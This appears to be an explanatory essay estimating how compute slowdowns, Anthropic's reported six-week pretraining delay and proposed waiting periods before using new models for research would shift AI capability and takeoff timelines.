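A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. For instance, suppose time horizons double every seven months for three years and every 14 months after that. A milestone five doublings away arrives on time, but one ten doublings away takes 104 months instead of 70. If the flattening in the data is real, the delays are longer, with week-long tasks arriving seven years late instead of two.

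The model assumes that labour has no effect on algorithmic progress, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. With fixed compute, progress can only slow down. Whitfill and colleagues defend this assumption as a plausible simplification if experiments are the main bottleneck. When they add human researchers, halving compute growth reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers could make a much larger difference, because their numbers can keep growing when compute does not.

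Later evidence suggests that AI labour already speeds up AI progress. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's researchers attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI, which the 2025 model leaves out. This makes a forecast based on compute alone less reliable, and a slowdown in compute might delay AI by less than such a forecast implies. It does not refute the link between compute and progress, because Anthropic's compute was also growing unusually fast.

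### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and main stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. WPXI reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by then.

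The AI Futures Project estimated that slowing compute would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low and stresses that research and development continue during the delay.

Gan's equation helps explain how a six-week postponement can cause a delay of only a few days. Even if Anthropic stopped all capability research for six weeks at the start of an 18-month takeoff, the takeoff would end only about 15 days late, because chips would keep accumulating. But Anthropic has postponed only its final training runs. If these take up about 10% of its research compute, as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI's spending, leaving those chips idle would slow research by 5% at ε = 0.5, or about two days of lost progress over six weeks. The AI Futures Project's model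 is far more detailed, so the close match between the two results is partly luck.

This calculation could be wrong in either direction. Anthropic can use the idle chips for experiments, which would reduce the loss. It can also train faster in January. If its compute doubles every six months, it will have 17% more by then, enough to shorten a 100-day run to 85 days. But a new model would have helped with research, and that help will now come later.

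The AI Futures Project estimates that a much shorter wait would have a larger effect if it applied to every new model. Anthropic has said that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using new frontier models for capabilities research. Lifland expects that if Anthropic did this throughout takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. A waiting period slows every round of AI improving AI, whereas the pretraining delay affects a single run.

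*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial". He was comparing it with the lead that American developers have over one another, which is rarely more than a few months. His description does not directly contradict the estimate of two to three days, because a company can give up a large part of its lead without greatly changing the date when the world gets dangerous AI.

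In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley objects that the announcement involved more than a delay, because Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. The estimate of two to three days covers only the postponed training run. Any further slowdown from moving staff depends on whether people or experiments limit Anthropic's research. If experiments do, the remaining staff could use the same chips and progress might hardly slow.
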